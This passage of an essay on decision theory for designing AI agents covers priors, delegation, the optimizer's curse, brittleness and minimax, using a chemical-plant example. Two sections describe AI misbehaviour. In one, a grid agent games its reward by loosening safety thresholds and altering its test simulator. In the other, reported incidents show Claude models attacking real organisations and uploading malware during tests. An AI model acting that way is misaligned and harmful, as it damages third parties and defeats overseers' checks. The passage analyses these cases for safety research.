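None of this requires the agent to ignore what it learns. Suppose the chemical plant installs an alarm that catches 90% of faults and sounds falsely in 1% of good batches. The designers still start from a fault probability of 1 in 2,000. When the alarm sounds, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.0005}{0.9\times 0.0005+0.01\times 0.9995}\approx 4.3\%.$$

| | No alarm | Alarm |
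|---|---|---|
| Designers' probability of a fault | about 1 in 20,000 | about 4.3% |
| New procedure | 9.95 | −33.5 |
| Ask the engineer | 9.00 | 8.83 |
| Standard procedure | 6 | 6 |

The designers therefore want an agent that asks after an alarm and otherwise uses the new procedure. They can work this out before the first batch runs. This policy is worth 9.937 per batch by their prior, compared with 9.495 for always using the new procedure.

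The same reasoning works for any evidence. A policy's expected utility is a sum over the things the agent might observe, and what the agent does after an alarm normally affects only the batches in which the alarm sounds. So after each observation, the best policy takes the action the designers would favour if they had made the same observation and updated on it. The case of the predictor and the digit of pi is an exception, because what the agent would do if the digit were odd affects its reward if the digit is even.

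The agent's own conclusions are evidence too. Suppose it can study the sensor readings behind an alarm, and sometimes decides that the alarm is false and the chance of a fault is only 1 in 5,000. Its own probabilities then favor going ahead with the new procedure. But the designers need to know how often it reaches this conclusion when there really is a fault. If they expect it to dismiss 95% of false alarms and 20% of real ones, the probability of a fault after a dismissed alarm is still about 0.9% for them, and they want the agent to ask. If they expect it to dismiss only 1% of real alarms, that probability falls to about 1 in 2,100 and they want it to go ahead. Their preference changes when the expected share of real alarms dismissed is about 2%. Because a mistake would do so much harm, the designers need to trust the agent's analysis a great deal before they want it to act on it.

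### Free information

The alarm raises expected utility by 0.442 per batch, and in 1967 the statistician I. J. Good gave a general argument that free information never lowers it. Suppose someone will choose among acts $A_j$, and can first learn which of the answers $E_k$ to some question is true. Good's argument is that

$$\max_j\sum_k P(E_k)\,EU(A_j\mid E_k)\;\le\;\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j EU(A_j\mid E_k).$$

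The left side is the value of choosing now, when the agent must pick one act for every possible answer, and the right side is the value of learning the answer first, when the act can depend on it. The two are equal if the same act is best whatever the answer is.

The argument assumes that learning changes nothing except what the person knows. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes cases where this can fail. In one, finding out who the villain is spoils a crime novel. In another, a psychologist has put a dollar in whichever of two boxes you would pick without any evidence. If you simply choose, you are sure to get the dollar. If you first read a 90% reliable note about where the dollar is, you will follow it and expect only 90 cents. An agent whose behaviour other people predict could be in a similar position.

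Good also assumed that the person who learns will update by Bayes' rule on the prior used to value the information, and will then maximise expected utility. This assumption may be false when designers give information to an agent with its own beliefs. For example, the designers who expect the agent to dismiss 20% of real alarms value letting it act on its own analysis at 9.856 per batch, which is less than the 9.937 they would get if it could not analyse alarms and always asked.

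### When to defer entirely

The two proposals agree if the designers trust the agent enough. Philosophers have studied how much trust this takes under the heading of deference to experts. Let $\pi$ be the designers' probability function and $P$ the agent's, which the designers may not know. The traditional principle, called Reflection, is that on learning that the expert's probabilities are $\rho$, you should adopt $\rho$ yourself:

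$$\pi(\,\cdot\mid P=\rho)=\rho.$$

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) argue that Reflection is too strong because it rules out deferring to experts who might be unsure whether their own opinions are the expert ones. In their example, a person is split evenly between two possibilities, $a$ and $b$, and an expert is 90% confident of $a$ if $a$ is true and 80% confident of $b$ if $b$ is true. The expert is always closer to the truth than the person, so the person should be glad to let the expert decide. But if the person learns that the expert is 90% confident of $a$, the person can infer that $a$ is true and becomes certain of it, rather than 90% confident like the expert.

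Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring, for every possible decision, to let the expert's probabilities settle it. They prove that this holds exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[X\mid \mathbb{E}_P(X)\ge t\big]\ge t$$

for every quantity $X$ and every threshold $t$. They call this condition total trust. If you learn that the expert's estimate of something is at least 50, your own estimate must then be at least 50 as well. It isn't enough for the condition to hold when $X$ is the truth of a proposition, even if it also holds for conditional probabilities. Dorst and colleagues construct an expert who passes that weaker test but accepts, in every possible state, a bet that the person deferring expects to lose 0.26 on.

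Total trust can fail even when an expert is clearly useful. Total trust also implies the same requirement for conditional estimates, so it must hold among the batches in which the alarm goes off. When the agent puts the chance that such a batch is sound at 99.98%, the designers who worry about the agent's analysis put it at about 99.1%, so they do not totally trust the agent.

Someone can also trust an expert on one subject and still improve on the expert's opinion. *local trust*, a companion post to the paper, describes a weather forecaster called Alice. You think rain is 40% likely, and you would rather let Alice choose any bet on rain than choose it yourself using your 40%. But you know she is slightly overconfident, so when she announces 75% you move to 70%. Your best option is to hear her forecast and bet at 70%. Designer-belief optimality requires the equivalent of this, because the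 designers can choose a policy that corrects the agent's estimates for the errors they expect. The correction makes no difference if the designers totally trust the agent on every subject and the agent is certain of its own opinions, because total trust is then the same as Reflection.

### Delegating one task or every task

So far the agent has shared the designers' values. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, drop that assumption and ask when a principal, the person with the original authority to decide, should delegate to an agent with different beliefs and values. Their theorem on universal delegation covers a principal who is willing to hand over every decision problem. Let $c$ stand for one combination of beliefs $P_c$ and utilities $V_c$ that the agent might have, and let $u$ be the principal's utility function. If the agent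 is certain of its own beliefs and utilities, and the set of possible acts is rich enough, then universal delegation is rational exactly when, for all acts $a$ and $b$ and every $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u(a)\mid c]>\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u(b)\mid c]\;\Longrightarrow\;\mathbb{E}_{P_c}[V_c(a)]>\mathbb{E}_{P_c}[V_c(b)].$$

The agent must share every strict preference that the principal has after learning what the agent believes and wants, which is close to perfect alignment.

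Delegating a particular kind of task requires much less. Suppose the plant's agent has the designers' probabilities but values a disaster at −20 instead of −1000. With the alarm installed, it still uses the new procedure when there is no alarm. After an alarm, it values the new procedure at 8.71 and asking at 8.83, so it asks. The designers therefore lose nothing by delegating to it, even though it takes disasters far too lightly. But if the engineer's fee rises from 1 to 2, the agent stops asking after alarms, and the designers' expected payoff on those batches falls to −33.5, a change they could not have predicted from the agent's earlier record.

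When someone must decide whether to delegate before the problems are known, Herrmann and colleagues compare the average payoffs. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box containing −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut for 0. Bob knows one amount that isn't in the box, but his payoff from opening it is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers. Alice gets 2 on average by always opening the box and about 1.92 by letting Bob choose, so his information does not quite make up for his different interests.

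An agent may also have greater reach than its principal, meaning that it faces decision problems the principal never would. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and values, but Alice has three boxes and Bob has the same three plus two better ones. Bob's average payoff is 1.9 and Alice's is about 0.67. Greater reach can also make things worse, since a more capable agent may gain access to terrible options as well as good ones.

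Their rule for comparing agents with different reach scores each agent by the cost of its errors minus the gains from its good choices, with lower scores being better. This differs from expected utility because it counts a missed gain twice, as an error and as a reduction in gains. For example, an agent that is offered a sure 10 every time and takes it half the time scores 0. That is worse than the −1 of an agent that always takes a sure 1, even though the first agent earns five times as much. Designers who accept the argument for expected utility should compare expected payoffs directly.

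### When the designers disagree or cannot say what they believe

These theorems assume a single principal with a single set of beliefs, but a design team may have several. If the members share a utility function, the agent can use a weighted average of their probabilities and will never go against a preference they all share. If their values differ too, an agent that averages both probabilities and payoffs can go against such a preference. Suppose one designer puts the chance of a fault at 1 in 2,000 and the payoff from a disaster at −1000, while another puts them at 1 in 100 and −50. Without the alarm, both prefer the new procedure to asking. The averages are about 1 in 190 and −525, at which the new procedure is worth 7.19 and asking 8.98, so the agent asks. Economists call this spurious unanimity, because the designers agree for incompatible reasons. Designer-belief optimality does not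 determine whether the agent should follow a preference shared in this way.

Designers can sometimes identify the optimal policy without putting an exact number on their beliefs. With the alarm, asking when it sounds and otherwise using the new procedure is optimal for any initial fault probability between about 1 in 90,000 and 1 in 103. The designers need only believe that the probability lies in that range and that they have the alarm's error rates right. Without the alarm, they would have to judge whether the probability was above or below 1 in 1,006.

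In harder cases, the agent must infer what its designers believe. Demski accepts that human beliefs are probably incoherent, so a policy-aligned agent must separate real beliefs from mistakes, much as a value learner must do with values. The agent also needs its own beliefs to do this, and if they are bad enough, it may misjudge what the designers would approve. Wei Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", was not sure that his own probabilities contained anything an AI should use uncritically. He would want the AI to use its greater intellect to find the correct prior, if there is one. But if probabilities only express how much a person cares about each possible world, then perhaps the AI should use his.

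An agent that knows much more than its designers may also act on evidence they could not understand, or consider possibilities they have never thought of. Demski suggests judging simplified descriptions of its policy, but admits that this is not entirely satisfactory because it is unclear what would make such a description accurate. Another commenter suggests that the AI use its own beliefs, but ask for clarification whenever they lead to a very different choice from the one human beliefs would support. In the plant, the agent would call the engineer before dismissing an alarm that still worried its designers. This works only if someone can answer in time, and nobody can in Demski's case of the disputed plan.

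## What happens when the designers' beliefs are wrong?

An agent can be optimal by its designers' beliefs and still do badly, because the beliefs may be wrong. In the chemical plant, designers who think that 1 batch in 2,000 is faulty expect the new procedure to earn 9.495 per batch. If the true rate is 1 in 100, it earns

$$10-\frac{1010}{100}=-0.1,$$

while asking the engineer would earn 8.96. The opposite mistake is far cheaper. Designers who believe in a rate of 1 in 100 when the truth is 1 in 2,000 have the agent ask, and lose only about 0.5 per batch.

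Data can correct a wrong estimate of the fault rate, but slowly. If the first faulty batch destroys the plant, the correction comes too late. Suppose the designers hold their belief about as firmly as if they had already seen 1 fault in 2,000 batches, so that after $n$ more batches with $k$ faults the agent's estimate is $(1+k)/(2000+n)$. At the true rate, the first fault comes at around batch 100. This raises the estimate only to 1 in 1,050, still below the switching point of 1 in 1,006, so the agent continues with the new procedure. It usually starts asking only after a second disaster. An agent that had been asking all along would have learned of the same two faults from the engineer, without any disaster.

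### Picking the option with the best estimate

Estimates can be right on average and still mislead whoever chooses between them. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value will, on average, turn out worse than its estimate, even if no single estimate is biased. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ an unbiased estimate of it. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $j$ the one that is really best. Then

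$$\mathbb{E}[V_{i^*}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[V_j]\;=\;\mu_j\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[\mu_{i^*}].$$

The first step holds because $i^*$ has the highest estimate, and the last because $j$ has the highest true value. If the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normal, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and about two with thirty.

Rare disasters make this worse. Suppose the plant's designers test ten versions of the new procedure on 100 batches each, and every version has a true fault rate of 1 in 100. Each version has a 37% chance of showing no faults, so there is about a 99% chance that at least one of the ten will show none. The designers choose that version and expect it to earn 10 per batch, but it earns −0.1 on average.

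Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate by Bayes' rule before comparing them. If true values vary around a mean $m$ with variance $\tau^2$, and the errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the adjusted estimate is

$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V_i-m).$$

This pulls noisy estimates strongly towards the mean. If $m$ and the variances are right, the adjusted estimate of the chosen option is no longer too high on average. A blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes the method as hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which each option's record helps to estimate the others. In the plant, the ten trials together contain about 10 faults in 1,000 batches, which is a good reason to doubt the clean record.

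The same bias affects AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep whichever change tests best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that lowers performance by $e$, measured by a test with a standard error of $e$. The change passes the test about 16% of the time, and when it does, it appears on average to improve performance by about $0.5e$.

A Bayesian adjustment also needs the right kind of model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is accurate on past data, the data come from a randomised trial, and the analyst evaluates the choice on separate data. The model predicts an outcome for the chosen treatment that is close to the best any treatment can achieve, but the treatment achieves nothing. This happens because the model has the wrong shape and the optimiser picks a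 treatment at the far end of the range, where the model's error is largest.

### A prior that no experience can change

The agent in Section 2 that never lifts its arm is a mild case of a more general problem. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, proves that a Bayesian agent with a prior over all computable environments can be made to follow almost any policy.

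The construction starts from an ordinary prior of this kind, whose combined predictions are $\xi$, and an arbitrary computable policy $\pi$. Leike and Hutter add an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first departure from $\pi$, it gives a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts make the same predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights and the agent keeps giving $\nu$ a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, departing from $\pi$ is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. The agent therefore keeps following $\pi$ as long as the expected value of $\pi$ is above $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent is about 99% sure that any departure leads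 to hell, and it will follow almost any policy with an expected value above 0.01.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It differs from overestimating a risk. If the plant's agent started out believing that nearly every batch was faulty, it could still ask the engineer for a while and find out that it was wrong. It would expect to lose at most 1 per batch compared with the standard procedure. A dogmatic agent expects to lose everything if it experiments even once.

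An agent can be Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives some weight to every computable environment and still do worse than guessing at random. In a task where it earns 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can make it get only every third bit right. On a measure of intelligence that averages reward over all computable environments, it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, there is a universal prior under which doing nothing is almost optimal. Calling an agent optimal therefore means very little until someone has examined the prior. Leike and Hutter regard their bad priors as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one.

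*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the theorem to classes of environments that do not contain the agent's own mixture. One exception is an agent that maximizes only its next reward, which predicts sequences well under any such prior because the prospect of later punishment doesn't affect its choices. Forcing the agent to explore also helps, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes, but an agent that explores enough to escape a dogmatic prior may fall into real traps.

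As with the agent's arm, designers who use their real beliefs have little reason to worry about this result, but it is a reason for caution for those who adopt a ready-made prior because it sounds impartial.

### When more data does not help

Diaconis and Freedman (1986) explain in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* that enough data will overwhelm any prior that doesn't rule out the truth when there are finitely many possible outcomes, as with a coin, a die, or a batch that is either sound or faulty. This can fail when there are infinitely many. In an example Freedman constructed in 1963, the truth is a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4. The prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of that distribution, but as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

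Bayesians tended to reply that nobody would use a prior like that. Diaconis and Freedman therefore looked at priors that practising Bayesians had proposed for an ordinary problem, estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution from noisy measurements. For some smooth distributions with three peaks, the Bayesian estimate ends up near one of two wrong values, each with probability about one half, although the simple average of the measurements converges on the true centre.

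A theorem by Joseph Doob implies that a Bayesian can be certain in advance of converging on the truth, but this certainty is relative to the prior. The set of truths on which the method fails has zero probability under the prior, but the actual truth may still be in that set. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) argues that the counterexamples show only that a condition is missing, which Lorraine Schwartz published in 1965. Her theorem requires the prior to give positive probability to distributions arbitrarily close to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how badly one distribution predicts data from another, and is infinite if the first rules out something that happens under the second. Under Schwartz's condition, the posterior converges on the truth in the same sense that Diaconis and Freedman use. Even for a stricter sense of convergence,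 *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) finds only one known counterexample that meets the condition, and describes it as clearly contrived.

Still, people do break the condition by accident. Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, gives an example he found while reviewing someone else's work, and it transfers easily to the plant. Suppose a fault is a pressure reading above some limit. The designers' best guess about the distribution of readings puts 1 in 2,000 above the limit, but the truth is 1 in 100. They use a Dirichlet process, a common prior over distributions, with a parameter $\alpha$ that sets how many observations their guess is worth. They don't know what $\alpha$ should be, so they put a prior on it too and estimate it from the data.

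The trouble is that distributions drawn from a Dirichlet process produce repeated values, and produce fewer of them when $\alpha$ is large. Real pressures, measured exactly, never repeat. Every new reading therefore counts as evidence for a larger $\alpha$, and so for trusting the original guess more. What happens in the long run depends on how much weight the prior gives to very large values of $\alpha$:

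| Prior on $\alpha$ | What the posterior settles on | Estimated fault rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal (thin tail) | The truth | 1 in 100 |
| Exponential with rate 1 | About 68% truth and 32% original guess | About 1 in 143 |
| Half-Cauchy (heavy tail) | The original guess | 1 in 2,000 |

In the last case, the agent could indefinitely see one reading in a hundred exceed the limit and still estimate the rate at 1 in 2,000. The prior has full support, meaning that it gives some probability to distributions near any given one, and many analysts would choose a heavy tail to express ignorance.

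### When no hypothesis is true

More often, none of the designers' hypotheses is true. Suppose the plant's designers assume that every batch has the same chance of a fault, but only chemicals from one small supplier cause faults, in 1 batch out of 20. If that supplier provides 1% of the chemicals, the records show an overall rate of 1 in 2,000, and more records will make the designers more confident in that rate. If the plant then switches entirely to the small supplier, the new procedure's expected payoff drops to −40.5.

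Under fairly general conditions, a Bayesian whose hypotheses are all false converges on the one closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. That hypothesis may still be poor at predicting the events that matter. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, give the example of fitting a normal distribution to data that are not normal. The fit gets the mean and standard deviation right, but it can underestimate the chance of a value at least six standard deviations from the mean by a factor of 14 million. They admit that this case is extreme, since a moderate amount of data would reveal so large a discrepancy. A distribution that looks normal in the middle but has somewhat fatter tails, where catastrophes lie, is harder to detect.

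Owhadi and his coauthors then ask what happens if the model is only slightly wrong. They take a prior over models and consider every prior that results from moving the models by at most a small distance. Their theorem requires that the probability of an observation falling in a small region shrinks to zero with the size of the region, for all the models at once. Most models of continuous data satisfy this. If the measurements are precise enough, the slightly altered priors can produce posterior estimates anywhere in the range that the original prior allowed. They call this brittleness, and it occurs however small the alteration is and however many data points there are.

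A small change in how probable a model makes the data can greatly change its estimate. In the simplest example, the goal is to estimate the mean of a distribution between 0 and 1 from a single data point, 0.5. The original model gives an estimate of one half. A second model is almost identical, but in a very narrow interval around 0.5 it makes observations extremely improbable unless the distribution is concentrated near 1. Given the data point 0.5, the second model therefore gives an estimate close to 1. The two models differ so little that no one could have used prior knowledge to choose between them.

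An obvious objection is that somebody has to place the gap where the data will fall. Owhadi and colleagues reply that analyses of the worst prior in a set always let that prior depend on the data. They also show that ruling out extreme gaps does not entirely remove the problem. In another example, a bound on an estimate starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.8 if the probabilities that models assign to the data may differ from a reference value by up to a factor of 2 in either direction. With a factor of 10, it rises to about 0.99. The bound stays at 0.5 if all the models must assign the data the same probability, but then nobody can learn anything from the data.

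Other researchers have narrowed the result. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) proves that posteriors are stable under a different measure of how close two models are. *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference* (2014) also finds robustness, at least as the amount of data grows, if changes to the prior are measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, but not if they are measured by the distances in the brittleness theorem. *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) proposes updating on the fact that the data lie near the observed values, rather than on the exact values. In practice this roughly means raising the likelihood to a power below 1, so that each data point counts for less. *Well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems in quasi-Banach spaces with stable priors* (2017) points out that brittleness appears as the data become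 infinitely precise, and leaves open whether coarsening works in general. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) concedes that the problem does not seem to be mainly Bayesian.

Brittleness therefore seems a weak reason to expect an ordinary Bayesian analysis to go badly wrong, because real errors in a model are not chosen to do the most damage given the data. It is a better reason to doubt claims that a conclusion must be safe because the model is nearly right.

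### A flaw in the argument

Designers may also get a probability from an argument that contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report on the risk of a catastrophe gives its probability only on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. Call that probability $r$. If the argument has a chance $q$ of being flawed, and the risk would then be $s$, the probability that a reader needs is

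$$(1-q)\,r+q\,s.$$

Suppose the report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would then be 1 in 1,000, the total is

$$10^{-9}\times 0.999+10^{-3}\times 10^{-3}\approx 10^{-6}.$$

The risk is a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. For a disaster with a payoff of −10 million, the expected loss rises from 0.01 to 10, enough to cancel everything the plant earns on a sound batch.

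A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably too low. Ord and his coauthors cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Even in hospitals, where a mistake can kill someone, about 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong. To make the chance of a flaw easier to estimate, Ord and his coauthors split the question into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. If each part has a 1% chance of failing, the whole argument has about a 3% chance of failing.

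The literature on the optimizer's curse contains its own example. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler report that an error in their simulation, which a consultant spotted, had made the curse look too small. For options whose true values are one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22.

When an estimate is one in a billion, the true risk could be much higher but hardly any lower. For moderate probabilities, a flaw in the argument could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion makes it less likely that every argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues recommend looking for one.

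### A misstated objective

So far the designers have been wrong about the world. They can also be wrong about whether the objective they give the agent is what they want. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues study an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a proxy reward $\hat r$, which only approximates the designers' true reward $r^*$. Both rewards depend only on outcomes, and not on how the agent brings them about. The main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about $r^*$ the proxy must contain if the agent's expected performance is to reach a safety threshold $V^\dagger$:

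$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\overline V+\overline\sigma/2)\big).$$

Here $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about outcome $o$ if it tried, averaged over environments. $\overline V$ and $\overline\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the best objective anyone could choose without knowing the environment or the designers' wishes. $\mathrm{Bern}(x)$ is the distribution of a coin flip that lands heads with probability $x$, and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first factor is large because the designers don't know which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to identify many safe outcomes, and the second is large when safe outcomes are rare.

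The theorem assumes that

- the agent finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward;
- the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and have the same distribution;
- the true reward is independent of which results the agent can bring about.

The bound depends heavily on its inputs. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\overline V+\overline\sigma/2$ is 0.001, the second factor is about 4 bits. If no outcome is attainable with a probability above one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is less than many AI training sets. Marklund and his coauthors give far larger figures, which are illustrative rather than measured. For a coding agent, they suggest that describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designers might need to describe millions or billions of them.

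The independence assumption is the most doubtful. Someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others, so anyone who learns the reward of one outcome can infer a lot about the rest. A second theorem allows for this by grouping outcomes that have the same reward, and gives a bound of the same form for groups. The bound stays large only if each whole group is hard to attain, and a broad group such as "the lights stay on" might be easy to attain.

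In the paper's example, an agent running an energy grid earns reward for fewer outages and for code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. A less capable agent could not do this. A third theorem shows that, for any positive amount of information, an agent that optimises some proxy up to some limit does better than an agent with no information. The theorem does not give a method for finding that limit.

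An agent that maximises a flawed proxy is not designer-belief optimal if its designers know about the flaw, because they would prefer a policy that accounts for it. The standard does not protect designers who mistake the proxy for their actual utility.

### Tests that were not isolated

In 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, discovered that it had been wrong about its own safety tests. Its July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth in September. According to Anthropic, each test asked the model to retrieve a secret from a fictional target, and each prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left that access open.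 None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

Anthropic had run these tests without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with its released models, which is standard practice and reasonable if a test is isolated. Outsiders' safety therefore depended mostly on the belief in isolation being correct. Anthropic later found that one of its existing safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. The incidents also had a common cause, because the same outside partner had built all the tests. Treating each test as an independent chance of failure would therefore have underestimated the risk.

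The models also held, or at least expressed, wrong beliefs. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite clear evidence that they were real. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and concluded that the internet was an elaborate copy, but stopped its attack when it realised its mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise included it.

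Designers who had taken the possibility of a misconfiguration seriously could have asked for better behaviour. Suppose they had put the chance that a test was online at 1 in 1,000, and the model then saw evidence 1,000 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The probability that the test was online would rise to about 50%, and the designers would surely want the agent to stop without waiting for certainty.

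But wrong beliefs only partly explain the incidents. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they mistook them for simulated ones. In September it withdrew that account and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness as well. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also distinguishes these cases from an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it still took unauthorised actions.

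### Would a broader prior help?

Bayesians usually reply to such failures that the designers should have started with a broader prior. This works well when the designers' mistake is a wrong number. If the plant's designers give even a 5.3% chance to a fault rate of 1 in 100, and otherwise believe in 1 in 2,000, the agent should ask the engineer. If they go further and treat every fault rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and the first 1,005 batches are all sound, the agent asks about all 1,005 before it switches to the new procedure. The engineer's fees then come to 1,005, about as much as a single disaster costs. The fees are this low only because the plant has an engineer who can reveal faults safely.

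An agent with a broad prior can still fail to learn. A dogmatic prior covers every computable environment, and Linero's prior goes wrong because of the heavy tail that was meant to express ignorance. In the brittleness theorem, giving weight to every possible model widens the range of conclusions. How a prior distributes its weight matters as much as what it includes, and checking that distribution takes mathematical work like Schwartz's.

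Designers also can't list a possibility they haven't thought of. They can reserve some probability for "something else", as Ord and his coauthors in effect do, but they still have to decide how likely a catastrophe would be in that case. No data bear directly on that number, yet it can determine what the agent should do. In the plant example, suppose the designers reserve 1% for possibilities they have missed. The agent should use the new procedure if they put the fault rate under those possibilities at 1 in 100, but ask if they put it at 1 in 10.

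Some researchers conclude that a single prior is unsuitable when the designers' beliefs may be wrong. Infra-Bayesianism, for instance, is a theory of learning that uses sets of probability distributions, so that an agent can leave part of its environment undescribed. Worst-case methods still partly depend on the designers' beliefs, since a controller designed to handle a given range of errors can still fail outside that range.

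## What does planning for the worst case promise, and what does it cost?

Designers who plan for the worst case want a level of performance they can count on in every environment on their list. In the chemical plant, asking the engineer and using the standard procedure both guarantee such a level, but they give up some performance on every batch where nothing is wrong. The size of this loss depends mostly on which environments the designers list and on whether an improbable one counts as much as a probable one.

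### Wald's game against nature

Abraham Wald, who proved the complete class theorem, treated a decision under uncertainty as a game against an imaginary opponent, nature. Nature picks the environment $\nu$, the designers pick a decision rule $\delta$, and their expected loss is $R(\nu,\delta)$. The minimax rule minimizes the largest expected loss across environments. Wald thought this rule was reasonable when no prior exists or the experimenter doesn't know the prior.

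Kempthorne (2016), in *Minimax Procedures*, a set of lecture notes, compares two versions of the game. If the designers move first, nature sees their rule and picks the environment where it does worst, so the minimax rule is their best choice. If nature moves first, it commits to a prior $w$, and the designers reply with a rule that is Bayes-optimal for $w$. Moving second can't hurt them. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that it doesn't help either, as long as there are finitely many environments and rules and both sides may randomise:

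$$\min_{\delta}\max_{\nu}R(\nu,\delta)\;=\;\max_{w}\min_{\delta}\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)R(\nu,\delta).$$

A prior that achieves the maximum on the right is called least favourable, and the minimax rule is Bayes-optimal for it. So a designer who follows Wald behaves like a Bayesian with that pessimistic prior.

Kempthorne also proves that a rule is minimax if it is Bayes-optimal for some prior that gives weight only to environments where the rule's loss is highest. This is because any other rule has at least as high an average loss under that prior, and its worst loss is at least its average. In the plant, asking has a regret of 1 on both sound and faulty batches, and it is Bayes-optimal for any fault probability from 1 in 1,006 to 3 in 4. Asking is therefore the minimax regret choice even if the agent may randomise, and every prior in that range is least favourable.

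With the two-button panel from Section 2, an agent that can't randomise has a worst-case regret of 1 whichever button it presses, even though for any prior one of the buttons has an expected regret of at most 1/2. Tossing a fair coin to choose the button lowers the worst-case expected regret to 1/2.

The theorem can also fail when there are infinitely many environments. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2022) gives a known counterexample that amounts to a contest between the designers and nature to name the larger whole number. Whichever side commits to a distribution first, the other can name a number that almost certainly beats it, so the equality fails. The equality returns if the set of environments is compact and expected loss varies continuously across it. Duanmu and colleagues prove that it also holds for every statistical decision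 problem if priors may assign infinitesimal probabilities. For problems with only a few possible decisions, like the plant's, *On the Existence of Least Favorable Distributions* (Lehmann, 1952) had already shown that a least favourable prior exists under a much weaker condition than compactness.

Researchers still use the correspondence. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026), for example, finds a minimax regret strategy for gathering data by showing that it must be Bayes-optimal for a symmetric least favourable prior.

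But a least favourable prior comes from the payoffs and not from evidence. If the engineer's fee doubles to 2, the range of least favourable priors in the plant becomes 1 in 503 to 1 in 2, although nobody has learned anything about faults. The effect is more striking when the task is to estimate a rate. For $S$ faults in $n$ batches, with squared error as the loss, the minimax estimate in Kempthorne's notes is

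$$\frac{S+\tfrac12\sqrt n}{n+\sqrt n},$$

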